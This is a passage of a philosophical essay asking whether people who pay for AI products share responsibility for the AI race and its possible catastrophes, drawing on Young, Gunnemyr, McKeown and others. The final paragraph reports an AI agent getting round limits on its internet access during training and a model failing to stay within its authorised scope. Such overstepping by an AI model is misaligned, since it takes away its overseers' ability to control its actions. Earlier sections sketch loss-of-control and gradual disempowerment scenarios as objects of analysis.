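Wars pose a milder version of the problem, since each one eventually ends. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) focuses on what it calls the "war machine", which includes the network of American bases abroad and contributes to one unjust war after another. It argues that a merit of Young's model is that it directs Americans' responsibility for the Iraq war towards abolishing that machine. By the same reasoning, AI buyers would be responsible for the AI race, which continues between releases and can still be changed. The comparison is limited because Americans could learn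 from one war before the next, while buyers who want to prevent an extinction have to learn from forecasts and near misses.

Climate change lies between the sweatshop and the AI catastrophe. Those who burned the most fuel have gained from it, while many of the losses will fall on poorer countries and on people who are now children. Some of the worst outcomes may never happen. But the planet has already warmed measurably, so nobody has to guess whether the process does harm, whereas there is no comparable measurement for the AI race.

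A catastrophe might also be the last event in a long series. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a scenario in which AI causes many disruptions, each serious only locally, that gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and people's trust in one another. A modest shock could then start a chain of failures that ends in irreversible collapse. In that case, reformers would have had plenty to work on beforehand, including the harms described by Buddeberg and by Lin and Chen.

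### When one company is at fault

If investigators found that a single developer had ignored its own safety tests and caused a disaster, the case would seem to be one for a prosecutor, and Jude Browne, a political theorist at Cambridge, would probably want to keep it apart from structural injustice. *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025), begins with Young because most thinking about how to govern technology is still about liability. Browne asks who is responsible where nobody is liable, and she sees political merit in distinguishing liability from structural injustice more sharply than other scholars do. For her, structural injustice is hard to trace to anyone in particular. On that reading, a disaster traceable to one company would be an injustice of fault, though her book accepts that the two kinds overlap.

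The word "structural" can also mislead. In an online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligence between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A developer accused of negligence might use that suggestion to avoid blame. Young did not intend it, since her model still allows that individuals can be guilty.

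Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a more useful test. A risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of danger much the same. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. If any of several developers would have released the same model under the same pressure, identifying the one that did explains little beyond the timing of the disaster. But if the company at fault was unusually careless and its competitors had refused to take the same risk, the structure explains much less, and the customers' share of the responsibility is correspondingly smaller.

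The political theorist Maeve McKeown divides structural injustice into three types and holds powerful agents morally responsible in two of them. Pure structural injustice results from acceptable actions by people who mean no harm. In the avoidable type, powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and in the deliberate type they keep it going on purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses her scheme to argue that injustices in AI benchmarking, in which developers compare models on standard tests, are avoidable. The thesis *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* calls the mining of minerals for AI an avoidable injustice and the exploitation of AI's workers a deliberate one.

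Most of the danger in the AI race looks avoidable in McKeown's sense, because a handful of companies and governments could agree to slow down. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, held developers "primarily responsible" because they design and train the models. But such an agreement is easier to imagine within a country than between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that states have no common authority to enforce safety rules on them. They quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. If each side reasons this way, both may end up with weapons neither wanted.

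### Losing influence slowly

The AI catastrophe that comes closest to Young's definition would happen gradually rather than in a single accident. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system turning against them. They think institutions serve people reasonably well at present partly because citizens vote and consumers choose what to buy, but more because institutions need human work. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need people who earn enough to pay tax. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

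If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that does not. Wages then make up less of the economy, and households have less to spend. A government that depends on taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to be replaced by those who don't, much as Young's factory owner expects to lose his contracts if he installs ventilation.

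In the milder outcome they describe, relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer have much influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, people cannot reliably get food or land because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. Relative disempowerment is at most a form of domination, while absolute disempowerment is also deprivation.

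A gradual catastrophe avoids most of the difficulties of treating a sudden disaster as a structural injustice. The harm builds up over years, it comes from many people's ordinary decisions, and the owners of AI companies would gain from it for a long time. AI buyers are also more directly involved. A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with an AI subscription carries out part of the process, whereas it is connected to an accident in a developer's laboratory only by the fee it pays.

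Extreme cases are harder to classify, however. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power might pass to AI systems, and that even the systems' owners could eventually lose out. Young defines structural injustice in terms of processes that let "others" dominate, presumably meaning other people. If machines held the power and no human directed them, it is not clear that anyone would be dominating anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also say they are not judging whether present institutions are just, so the charge of injustice has to come from another source.

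The forecast may also be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual accounts, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled for a decade, or if voters reacted while governments still depended on their taxes, the process might stop well short of catastrophe. Slow disempowerment fits Young's definition better than a sudden accident does, but that does not make it more likely.

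### The three cases compared

The table applies each part of Young's definition to exploited data labour, to the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and to a sudden accident in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and does vast damage before anyone can stop it.

| Part of the definition | Exploited data labour | Slow loss of human influence | Sudden loss-of-control accident |
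|---|---|---|---|
| Social processes | Yes. Developers, contractors and customers all prefer low costs. | Yes. Firms, governments and households each choose AI for their own reasons. | Partly. Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, but one company's negligence might be enough. |
| Large groups | Yes. Workers in several poor regions. | Yes. Almost everyone who lives on wages, and later perhaps everyone. | Yes, though the group may be all of humanity, with nobody outside it. |
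| Systematic threat | Yes. Low pay and insecure contracts are normal in the trade. | Probably, if AI keeps improving and replacing workers. | Uncertain. Pressure to cut safety work is part of the race, but nobody knows how often it would lead to disaster. |
| Domination or deprivation | Both. Employers watch the workers closely and pay them very little. | Domination first, then possibly deprivation. | Deprivation if it happens. Before that, arguably domination, because a few companies decide how much danger others face. |
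| Gains for others | Yes. Developers save money and customers pay less. | Yes for owners of AI companies, at least until the late stages. | Yes until the accident, for investors, staff and customers. None afterwards if nobody survives. |

On this evidence, the AI race can be a structural injustice while it lasts, but a sudden accident is not itself one. The race puts large numbers of people in danger for the benefit of others and without their agreement, whether or not an accident ever happens. The third column depends on a judgement that the danger is real, which many critics of the AI industry would not accept.

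### Whether the danger is too speculative

*AI and the falling sky* argues that talk of existential risk makes headlines and draws attention away from immediate problems, including how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. This worry is especially strong for Young's model, which asks people to organise and campaign. An AI buyer has limited time for that, and working on the danger of rogue AI leaves her less time to work on the wages of data workers, who exist now and can tell her what they need. She also has no obvious way to check whether her efforts against a future catastrophe have done any good.

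Treating a merely possible disaster as enough to create a duty also raises a problem of principle, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any technology. Everyone who paid for a phone, a vaccine or a flight would have to campaign against some terrible outcome that nobody has good reason to expect. They would have so many duties that the theory would not help them decide what to do.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes how the two camps in this dispute see each other. Those who worry about catastrophe complain that their opponents dismiss the risk without good arguments. They say that AI's abilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody has a method for ensuring that AI systems share human goals. They think working only on biased algorithms may be futile if a catastrophe is coming.

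The points about growth and missing methods answer the objection of principle, because they give a specific reason to expect trouble from AI that does not apply to phones. They do not show how probable that trouble is, and a buyer should not pretend to know. Anthropic's decision to delay training a powerful model, despite strong demand, suggests that it takes the danger seriously. Companies also have an interest in making their products sound formidable, so a costly delay deserves more weight than anything they say.

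Much of what a cautious buyer would ask for makes sense on either view. Proper testing before release, for example, would guard against both ordinary failures like Uber's and catastrophic ones. When preventing catastrophe and helping data workers compete for her time, Young's model seems to favour the data workers, because the case for helping them doesn't depend on a forecast. A buyer who puts extinction first because so many more lives are at stake has a respectable reason, but it rests on the size of the harms, not on her connection to them.

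### Responsibility without structural injustice

Even if the race is a structural injustice, Young's model may not give the best account of who should act. Moellendorf accepted her description of the financial crisis but thought her view of responsibility fitted it badly. Young's view would make a poor cocoa grower, for example, responsible for reforming global finance because she takes part in the trade that spread the crisis. Moellendorf doubts that calling the grower responsible means much if people may not blame her for doing nothing. But if they may, the model comes close to blaming victims, which Young wanted to avoid.

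He considers two alternatives. One puts the burden on those who profit from an injustice, even if they did nothing wrong, just as someone who unknowingly bought a stolen painting may have to give it back. In the AI race, the burden would fall first on shareholders and the firms that make the most money from AI. The subscriber would owe a little, and the farmer in Mozambique would owe nothing. The other alternative is John Rawls's view that everyone has a natural duty to help bring about just arrangements, whatever they have done. An AI buyer would then have the same basic duty as a neighbour who has never used the product.

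Buddeberg also argues differently about catastrophe than about injustice. She extends shared responsibility to the physical threats from AI and worries particularly about its military use, which she compares to the nuclear arms race. Each side feels forced to build such weapons because the other might use them. But she does not try to show that these threats meet Young's definition. She says that people must examine the development of AI "beyond the standard of justice", relying on two German philosophers, Karl-Otto Apel and Hans Jonas.

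Apel held that people share responsibility simply because they can discuss their problems with one another. They are jointly responsible for noticing problems, bringing them into public debate and making sure that someone takes on solving them. This responsibility comes before any particular job or legal duty, and Apel meant it to cover humanity's collective actions on a planetary scale. Buddeberg takes from Jonas the "heuristic of fear", a rule that people with very powerful technology should let their fears guide them more than their hopes. She concludes that governments should slow AI down through further legal changes so that people do not lose control over it.

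Apel's kind of responsibility applies even if no one would gain from the catastrophe, the harm has not started, and no single company would be to blame. Jonas's rule is less dependable because competitors in a race also fear each other. A government that fears its rival's AI more than its own will want to speed up, as the parallel with nuclear weapons suggests.

The purchase also matters much less on Apel's view. Buddeberg addresses people both as users of AI and as members of the political public, and they belong to the public whether or not they pay for anything. The subscriber who gave up her AI assistant would still share the responsibility that Apel describes, whereas on Young's view her responsibility depends on taking part in the race.

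## Whether one purchase makes a buyer responsible

Under Young's model, the subscriber shares responsibility for changing the AI race as soon as she pays for her assistant, because contributing to the process is enough, even though nobody could show what effect her $20 had. Several philosophers who share Young's concern for sweatshop workers think this test is unclear or identifies the wrong people.

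### Who is responsible, and for doing what

In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), the philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr separates two principles in Young's model. Under the limiting principle, a person shares a responsibility to challenge an unjust process if and only if she participates in it. The allocative principle then guides what she should do, based on her power, privilege, interest and ability to act with others.

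"If, and only if" makes participation both necessary and sufficient for the responsibility, so everybody inside the process has it and nobody outside does. Gunnemyr quotes Young's last book for the claim that participation is sufficient: "No one who participates in processes that produce structural injustice is exempt from responsibility". Gunnemyr rejects both conditions. If he is right, someone who has never bought an AI product could owe more than the subscriber does, and some subscribers might owe nothing.

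### People outside the trade

Gunnemyr's main counterexample comes from McKeown's work on contract slavery in Thai brothels. Parents in northern Thailand, Laos, Burma and Cambodia sell teenage daughters to brothel owners. The girls sign contracts that bind them to work until the owner decides they have repaid the purchase price with interest. Gunnemyr imagines people who could obstruct this trade without much sacrifice, perhaps by reducing demand or improving the families' incomes. They have never bought sex, owned a brothel or encouraged the belief that children owe their parents a debt. The limiting principle gives them no responsibility to act, which seems wrong. It also implies that campaigners against rhino horn and fur farming, most of whom buy neither rhino horn nor fur, are mistaken about their own duties.

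The principle also has a practical drawback, because the people who do participate often profit from the injustice and so are the least likely to end it.

McKeown responds by widening the idea of participation, arguing that everyone now acts within one global economy and so has some responsibility for the injustices inside it. Gunnemyr finds it hard to believe that buying bread at a local supermarket could be what obliges him to fight slavery in Thai brothels. The wider principle also leaves out injustices outside the global economy. He asks whether people who could have obstructed the Khmer Rouge with little sacrifice would have had no responsibility to do so because the regime had sealed Cambodia off.

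A parliamentary aide who drafts rules on testing AI models, but has never paid for one, resembles these outsiders. She could probably do more about the AI race than several thousand subscribers. A defender of Young might reply that the aide does participate, since her pension fund may own shares in Nvidia and developers may have trained their models on things she wrote online. Young did not say exactly where participation stops. But millions of people have ties like these, so it is her job, rather than these ties, that explains why she in particular ought to act.

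Young could also accept that the aide has a duty but deny that it is a duty of justice, since she thought that people owe basic moral respect even to those with whom they have no social connection. That would answer some of the counterexamples, but it would leave the most useful people out of the model. Gunnemyr also finds a tension within the model. Power is a major factor in what a participant should do, so it is odd that it has no bearing on who is responsible. Young resisted basing duties on ability alone because that leads towards the utilitarian view, which critics find too demanding. Gunnemyr's version is milder, since it asks people to act only where they can help and the burden on them is reasonable.

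### Participants with an excuse or a weightier duty

Taking part is also not always enough to make someone responsible. A girl locked up by a brothel owner takes part in the trade that enslaves her, so the limiting principle gives her a responsibility to help change it. A garment worker may know that her employer would dismiss her for joining a union. A single parent with several badly paid jobs buys cheap clothes and has no free evenings for campaigning. Even someone with money and time takes part in the garment trade, the fishing industry, global warming and much else, and could not work to change all of them.

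Young's main reply was that people have discretion over how they meet the responsibility. Gunnemyr adds on her behalf that they might also choose when to meet it. A worker who can't safely speak up this year may be able to in five years. This helps with many cases, but some people will die before they get the chance. Young also held that those who fall short are open to criticism, not blame. Gunnemyr's best guess is that she meant something like a teacher's comments on an essay, which point out what is missing without accusing the student. But it makes no sense to criticise someone, however kindly, for not doing what she can't do, whether she is a student who can't get a book or the girl in the brothel.

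He proposes two repairs. The first, which he takes from McKeown, excuses people who have no reasonable opportunity to act, such as the girl in the brothel. The second treats the responsibility as a pro tanto duty, meaning a serious reason to act that a stronger duty can outweigh. A worker who could join a union without danger to herself, but whose family would go hungry if she lost her job, still has the responsibility, though her duty to her family outweighs it. The very young and people with severe mental illness do not have this responsibility, because they lack the full agency it requires.

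The ordinary AI subscriber can't easily claim either repair, because she could write to the company or join a campaign without losing her job or her home. At most she can say that her limited time is better spent on other causes, a judgment that could change next year.

An excuse for buying is also not an excuse for doing nothing about the AI race. A blind customer who relies on an AI assistant to describe his surroundings has an excellent reason to keep paying for it, but that reason does not excuse him from a duty to press for safer development, because he can do both.

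### Five other grounds

If participation is the wrong test, something else must explain why so many people felt that the anti-sweatshop campaigners were right. Gunnemyr takes five possible explanations from the philosophers David Miller and Daniel Butt. People may acquire a duty to remedy an injustice by causing it, being morally responsible for it, benefiting from it, having communal ties with those who suffer it, or being able to change it. Participants usually meet at least one of these conditions, so it is easy to conclude that participation itself creates the duty.

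Moral responsibility, in this sense, involves intending or foreseeing a harm, or carelessly failing to prevent it. Gunnemyr thinks it applies to multinational clothing companies that knowingly keep bad conditions going. The idea of communal ties is looser. Miller meant the bonds within families, groups of colleagues and nations, and Gunnemyr thinks everyone who takes part in the garment trade might count as a community. The table applies the five grounds to the subscriber and the parliamentary aide.

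| Ground | Subscriber | Aide who buys no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the injustice | Weak. Her fee adds a few billionths to a developer's revenue. | Weak, unless letting the race continue counts as causing it. |
| Moral responsibility | Very little. She may foresee danger but controls none of it. | Little, unless she neglects a risk that her job requires her to deal with. |
| Benefit | Clear. Competition gives her a better assistant sooner, and probably a cheaper one. | Slight, perhaps through her pension. |
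| Communal ties | Some with data workers whose labour she relies on, but few with bystanders abroad. | Strong with fellow citizens, but no stronger than the subscriber's with people abroad. |
| Capacity | Small alone, larger with other customers. | Large, because she helps to write the rules. |

Benefit is the subscriber's clearest connection, and it is stronger for AI than it might seem. OpenAI's customers do not cover its costs, so investors who hope to win the race pay for part of the service. But capacity is probably the most important ground when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and it makes the aide more responsible than the subscriber. Gunnemyr admits that he describes the grounds only briefly, and he gives no rule for weighing them, so someone who thinks benefit matters most could still hold the subscriber more responsible.

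On his list, paying for an assistant would be a fairly reliable sign that the buyer benefits from the race and contributes to it a little, but it would not create a responsibility directly. If a woman bought her father a year's subscription and never used it herself, she would have less responsibility than he would on the ground of benefit and more on the ground of causation.

A defender of Young can reply that capacity is not separate from social connection. In *Structural Responsibility* (2024), Mara Marin argues that responsibility belongs to people whom unjust structures have made what they are, because this gives them the power to transform those structures. A customer can threaten to take her money elsewhere only because she is a customer, and the aide can draft rules only because she works for a parliament that governs the industry. This explains the aide's responsibility better than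 her pension fund does. It helps less with Gunnemyr's other outsiders, such as scientists who live cut off from the world economy and happen to have invented something that would help garment workers.

### What connects a buyer to the race

Young often wrote that people are "connected" to an injustice, without saying what kind of connection she meant. In *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), McKeown distinguishes three possible meanings and finds problems with each.

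Existential connection is roughly the tie people have just by sharing a world. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas held an extreme view of this kind. McKeown, in *Responsibility* (2022), describes his view as moving but overwhelming, since it makes each person answerable for every other before she has done anything. His view may have inspired Young, but it does not fit a model in which responsibility comes from what people do. In this sense, the subscriber and the farmer in Mozambique would be equally connected to the AI race.

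Dependent connection means relying on others, much as in O'Neill's argument. The subscriber depends on the race because she expects a better model every few months. McKeown objects that Young also assigned responsibility to the victims of an injustice, who need not depend on it. Causal connection would mean helping to bring the injustice about, and McKeown doubts that individuals can be said to do that.

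McKeown emphasises reproduction, the idea that people keep a practice going by acting on its rules. For example, no one who speaks English today caused it to exist, and it would survive if any one speaker stopped, but it lasts only because people keep speaking it. McKeown concludes that people should minimise their part in reproducing harmful structures and act collectively to improve them.

If AI buyers are responsible because they help keep the race between developers going, attention shifts from their spending to their habits, such as switching to whichever model is ahead. People who use only free versions can have the same habit. A hospital that keeps an older, well-tested model for three years pays a developer but does less to keep the race going. On this view, paying is not the only way to take part and not always the most important one.

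### What "contribute" could mean

Reproduction still seems to be a kind of causing, and Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli make this point in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They complain that Young made responsibility depend on whether people "contribute to" an injustice without explaining what contributing is. It is presumably causal in some way, but different accounts of causation give different lists of responsible people.

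Suppose a company will train a new and riskier model if renewals bring in at least $300. Three accounts differ on when a customer contributes to that result. On the strictest, she contributes only if she is a difference-maker, meaning that the company would not have trained the model without her. On a looser account, she contributes if she joins in the process that produced the result, even if others had already done enough. On the third, which comes from legal theory, she contributes if some set of the actual conditions was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without her renewal.

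| Person | Difference-maker? | Joined in the process? | Necessary element of a sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three customers who each pay $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One of five customers who each pay $100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A customer who pays $1 when three others each pay $100 | No | Yes | No |
| An inspector who could have forbidden the training but did nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

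With five customers, the company could lose any one of them and still train the model, so no single customer determines whether it is trained. But any three of their payments are sufficient, and each of the three is necessary for that set to be sufficient. The $1 payment is not necessary to any sufficient set, because the other payments are multiples of $100 and no combination of them falls exactly $1 short. The inspector could have stopped the process, although she paid nothing and took no part in it.

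Barry and Ferracioli describe a case in which Alice and Helen each start a fire. The fires join and destroy Tony's house, which either fire alone would have burned down. Neither woman made a difference to the outcome, but both are liable. Barry and Ferracioli argue that Young ruled out liability for shoppers only because she assumed that people must make a difference to be liable, a strict test that legal theorists widely reject. On a broader test, ordinary buyers could be liable to bear some of the cost of putting an injustice right, even if nobody should punish them.

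Other accounts that Gunnemyr considers disagree about whether a shopper's purchase is a cause of what happens in the factory. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré reserved the word "cause" for a condition that stands out, perhaps because it is unusual or deliberate, and an ordinary shoe purchase does not stand out. For David Lewis, a cause was anything that influences how or when an event happens, directly or through a chain of events. On his account the purchase is a cause, because it affects the company's revenue, which affects its next order and so what happens in the factory.

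On the loosest test, joining in is enough, so the subscriber contributes to the AI race because her fee goes into the account that pays for computing. On the strict test, she almost certainly does not contribute. The result of the legal test depends on how developers decide to start a training run. If a developer had a fixed revenue target for starting one, millions of equal subscriptions could be combined in so many ways that some combination would reach the target only with hers. Developers probably don't have a single target, and then it is unclear which combinations would be enough to start a run. Young's claim depends on the loosest test, which also includes people whose part in the process is as small as the $1 customer's.

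Arif Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young on a related point. He reads Barry and Ferracioli as complaining that the model gives people too little guidance, and replies that injustices with so many contributors call for practical judgement, not a formula. That is a fair reply about what a buyer should do, but it does not settle who counts as a contributor. Judgement is a less satisfying answer to that question, because a person needs to know that the model applies to her before she can use it.

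Another approach bases responsibility on intention rather than causation. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who knowingly join a group project share responsibility for what it does, however small their own parts. Guljar thinks this suits a military unit or a conspiracy but not millions of shoppers who have no common plan. A doctoral thesis by Francis on collective harms such as carbon emissions argues that people can be accountable for what even an uncoordinated group does if they identify with its behaviour and see themselves as taking part in it. An enthusiast who follows every release and urges friends to switch might then be accountable for the AI race, while a subscriber who treats her assistant as a routine expense would not. This has the uncomfortable implication that buyers could avoid responsibility by taking no interest.

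### Whether one customer can make a difference

Some philosophers think the strict test is easier to pass than it looks. Shelly Kagan argued that someone who buys a chicken should consider the chance that her purchase triggers a larger order. If the butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, 24 out of 25 customers change nothing, but the other one causes the deaths of 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know which one she is should expect to cause one death on average.

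The same reasoning works for chips. Suppose a developer buys another $1 billion worth whenever its yearly sales rise by $1 billion. A buyer's $240 subscription has about one chance in 4.2 million of triggering an order, so its expected effect is $240 in chip purchases, the same as if the developer had spent her whole fee on chips. Her small share of revenue is therefore no excuse on its own.

Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains contain slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers further up may not notice a few missing sales, so the chance that one customer changes production can be much smaller than simple division suggests. AI developers have plenty of slack, because their cash reserves let them keep buying computing when sales are weak. A subscriber also has some information about where the thresholds might be. If sales are far from any level that investors care about,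 her expected effect is still above zero but much less than $240 worth, perhaps only a small fraction of what Kagan's argument implies.

Julia Nefsky questioned whether there has to be a threshold. Removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. Some collective harms may be similar, with no single purchase that triggers them. She argued that a person can help to cause a result without making a difference to it. Roughly, an act helps if the result might still not happen because too few people act that way. For example, a vote for a candidate who will win by a million votes can still help him win.

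Nefsky's idea suits Young's model better than Kagan's does, because Young also relied on people acting together. While it is still uncertain whether enough AI buyers will press developers to slow down, a subscriber who joins them can help, even if the campaign would have gone equally well without her. Being able to help gives her a reason to act in future, but it does not show that her past payments harmed anyone.

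### People who have to use AI at work

Many people use AI because their employer tells them to. An insurance claims handler, for example, may have to draft every letter with an assistant that her firm pays for. She is not an AI buyer, but if the firm pays by usage, her use can increase its bill, which counts as contributing on the loosest account.

In *With Power Comes Responsibility*, McKeown writes that individuals' contributions to structural injustice are "inadvertent or the product of social duress and therefore ..." (quoted in The Irish Times, 2024). She excuses them from blame, but not from the responsibility to help change the structure, a responsibility Young assigned even to garment workers.

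Gunnemyr's repairs offer a better way to judge her case. Whether she has a reasonable opportunity to challenge the race matters more than whether she could refuse the assistant. She has one if she could raise the subject at a staff meeting without harm to herself. If her manager has just dismissed a colleague for complaining about the software and she has children to support, her duty to them outweighs her duty to challenge the race. The executive who chose the supplier and signed the contract has neither excuse.

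A freelance translator is a harder case. Nobody orders her to subscribe to an AI tool, but her clients now expect work in half the time, and she would lose them without one. She is a buyer because she pays for the tool, but she is under much the same pressure as an employee. Young's model treats her as a participant whether she is classed with buyers or employees. If responsibility depends on benefit, though, she bears very little when the technology has cut her fees by more than the time it saves her is worth.

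### Whether cancelling ends the responsibility

If responsibility depends on taking part, a subscriber could apparently end hers by cancelling. Gunnemyr notes that Young leaves this unanswered. Gunnemyr asks whether a shareholder sheds her responsibility by selling her shares, and whether a person could escape all such duties by moving to the forest and cutting ties with civilisation. Under a literal reading of the limiting principle, both would lose their responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with Young's insistence that only collective action discharges it, since a subscriber could end her responsibility by cancelling without ever having met it.

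A full exit is also difficult. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Google still supports an AI developer. Someone who gives up AI assistants probably still uses a bank and a hospital that pay for AI, so she remains involved, but only on a broad reading of participation.

Barry and Ferracioli raise a similar problem about people who fail to act. They ask what Young would say in twenty years to those who could have helped and did not. If she did not hold their failure against them, nobody would have much incentive to act now. If she did, her view would come much closer to the liability model. The same choice arises for a subscriber who leaves after three years, when the developer has already spent her fees on models still in use.

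When a buyer stops buying, the effect on her responsibility differs across Gunnemyr's grounds. She no longer benefits from new models but keeps whatever the old ones brought her, such as a business she built with their help. What she has already caused stays the same. Her capacity to bring about change falls slightly, because a developer has less reason to listen to a former customer, although she can vote and campaign as before.

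Young compared political responsibility to the responsibility of parents and of chief executives. A chief executive who resigns passes her duties to a successor, but a parent who leaves home still owes something to the children. A subscriber who cancels is closer to the parent, because nobody takes over her share and the race she helped pay for goes on. She can reasonably claim to owe less than if she had stayed, but not to owe nothing.

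## When a buyer or developer is to blame

Young meant her model for injustices where no culprit can be found, so anyone applying it to AI buyers has to look for one first. A reckless company would rather share responsibility with millions of customers than answer for what it did, and sharing it would be unfair to the customers, who would carry part of someone else's burden. Blame is also useful in practice, because a court can make a guilty party pay, while nobody can enforce a responsibility whose content each person decides for herself.

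### Owing something without being guilty

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli think we can find someone liable for an injustice far more often than Young expected. Their defence of liability in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* uses the legal philosopher Jules Coleman's distinction between the grounds of liability, which are the reasons for holding someone liable, and its object, which is what she is liable to do or undergo. The object can be punishment or blame, but it can also be a share of the burden of putting an injustice right. Young often asked whether shoppers are guilty, although she wanted effort from them.

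Barry and Ferracioli would demand that effort from anyone whose conduct helps to sustain unjust rules, who can find out which reforms would help, and who can act without great sacrifice. They would not need to find the person guilty first. The liability model then excuses people who could not have known or could not help without great sacrifice, which they count in its favour. They also suspect that someone is to blame for Sandy's trouble finding a home. Politicians decide how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may leave flats empty, and Barry and Ferracioli trace most of her trouble to bad decisions of this kind.

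Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, extend the argument to shoppers. They argue that a person can be liable for a harm she did not intend, provided that she could reasonably have foreseen it and avoided contributing without great sacrifice. Foreseeable harm includes harm she would have learned about with reasonable effort. They point to the legal principle of due diligence, which requires companies to look for the harm they might do. Clothing companies long claimed that they could not control their subcontractors' factories. Campaigners answered that the companies should then pay for systems to monitor the factories.

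Barry and Macdonald also discuss the legal theorist Gunther Teubner's proposal that, when a network clearly causes damage but nobody can tell which member did it, each member should pay according to its share of the network. Suppose Anthropic's models caused $1 trillion of damage and a court divided the bill among its customers in proportion to a year's spending. A subscriber who pays $240 a year would owe about $3,000. A real court would surely pursue shareholders and suppliers first, and Teubner had businesses in mind, not individual subscribers, but the example shows that even a few billionths of a large enough loss can be a noticeable sum.

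We could hold the subscriber liable without condemning her, because people can act wrongly and still have an excuse. That brings Barry and Macdonald close to what Young wanted, but the subscriber has different responsibilities under the two models. If she is liable, she has a reason to reduce her own contribution to a future harm and to make up for a past one. Under Young's model, she should work with others to change the AI race, whatever her own contribution turns out to have been. For a catastrophe that has not happened, liability gives her only the reason to reduce her contribution, and only on one of the looser accounts of causation.

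### Pure, avoidable or deliberate

McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, argues that people are to blame for most structural injustices. McKeown disagrees with Young, who wrote as though structures constrained everyone in much the same way. In McKeown's view, structures reward some choices and penalise others without forcing anyone, and powerful people have more room to choose. A landlord gains from high rents but could charge less. In the South Bronx, a programme that gave poor families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases, so a government had a way to reduce evictions.

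| Kind of injustice | McKeown's conditions | Her example | What follows for an AI buyer if the race is of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Nobody intends or can foresee the injustice, and nobody has the capacity to remedy it without changing the whole system. | Perhaps climate change, though she doubts that any pure case exists. | Developers are no more to blame than she is. Everyone in the system has to help change it. |
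| Avoidable | People could foresee the injustice, and some have the capacity to remedy it but fail to. | Housing deprivation such as Sandy's. | Developers and governments are morally responsible. Her main task is to make them act. |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents intend the injustice because they benefit from it, and they keep it going although they could remedy it. | Sweatshops, where clothing multinationals lobby governments and write their own standards. | Developers are wrongdoers. If she knows this and goes on paying, she comes close to being an accomplice. |

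The AI race is not a pure case, because the people running it have warned of its dangers. *The Benchmark Trap* argues on similar grounds that the contest over test scores is not a pure case either, since its harms are now foreseeable.

Whether the race is deliberate depends on what it means to intend something. Developers intend to win, and they foresee the danger without wanting it. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, objects that McKeown never analyses intention, although her third category depends on it. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that a person can bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally without intending it. A developer that releases a model knowing that its rivals will then hurry would fit that description. McKeown's definition seems to require more, because the powerful must want the injustice for its benefits to them.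 No developer gains from a catastrophe, though each gains from running a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Bufacchi also fears that putting intention back into the theory turns structural injustice into ordinary wrongdoing and loses what was distinctive about it. This need not worry an AI buyer much, because a culprit would at least give her someone to pressure.

McKeown's account gives buyers a role even when others are to blame. She borrows the idea of a social alignment from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A teacher's grades give her power over students only because parents, universities and employers act on them. McKeown lists consumers among the groups whose cooperation supports the clothing multinationals, and AI buyers support developers in the same way.

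### Whether a developer can stop alone

The race is avoidable only if someone can change it, and developers have argued that none of them can do so alone. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on when to hold back. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the one step it could take without anyone else's agreement.

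Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work that year. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, which Press Trust of India linked to an AI agent that had got round limits on its internet access during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

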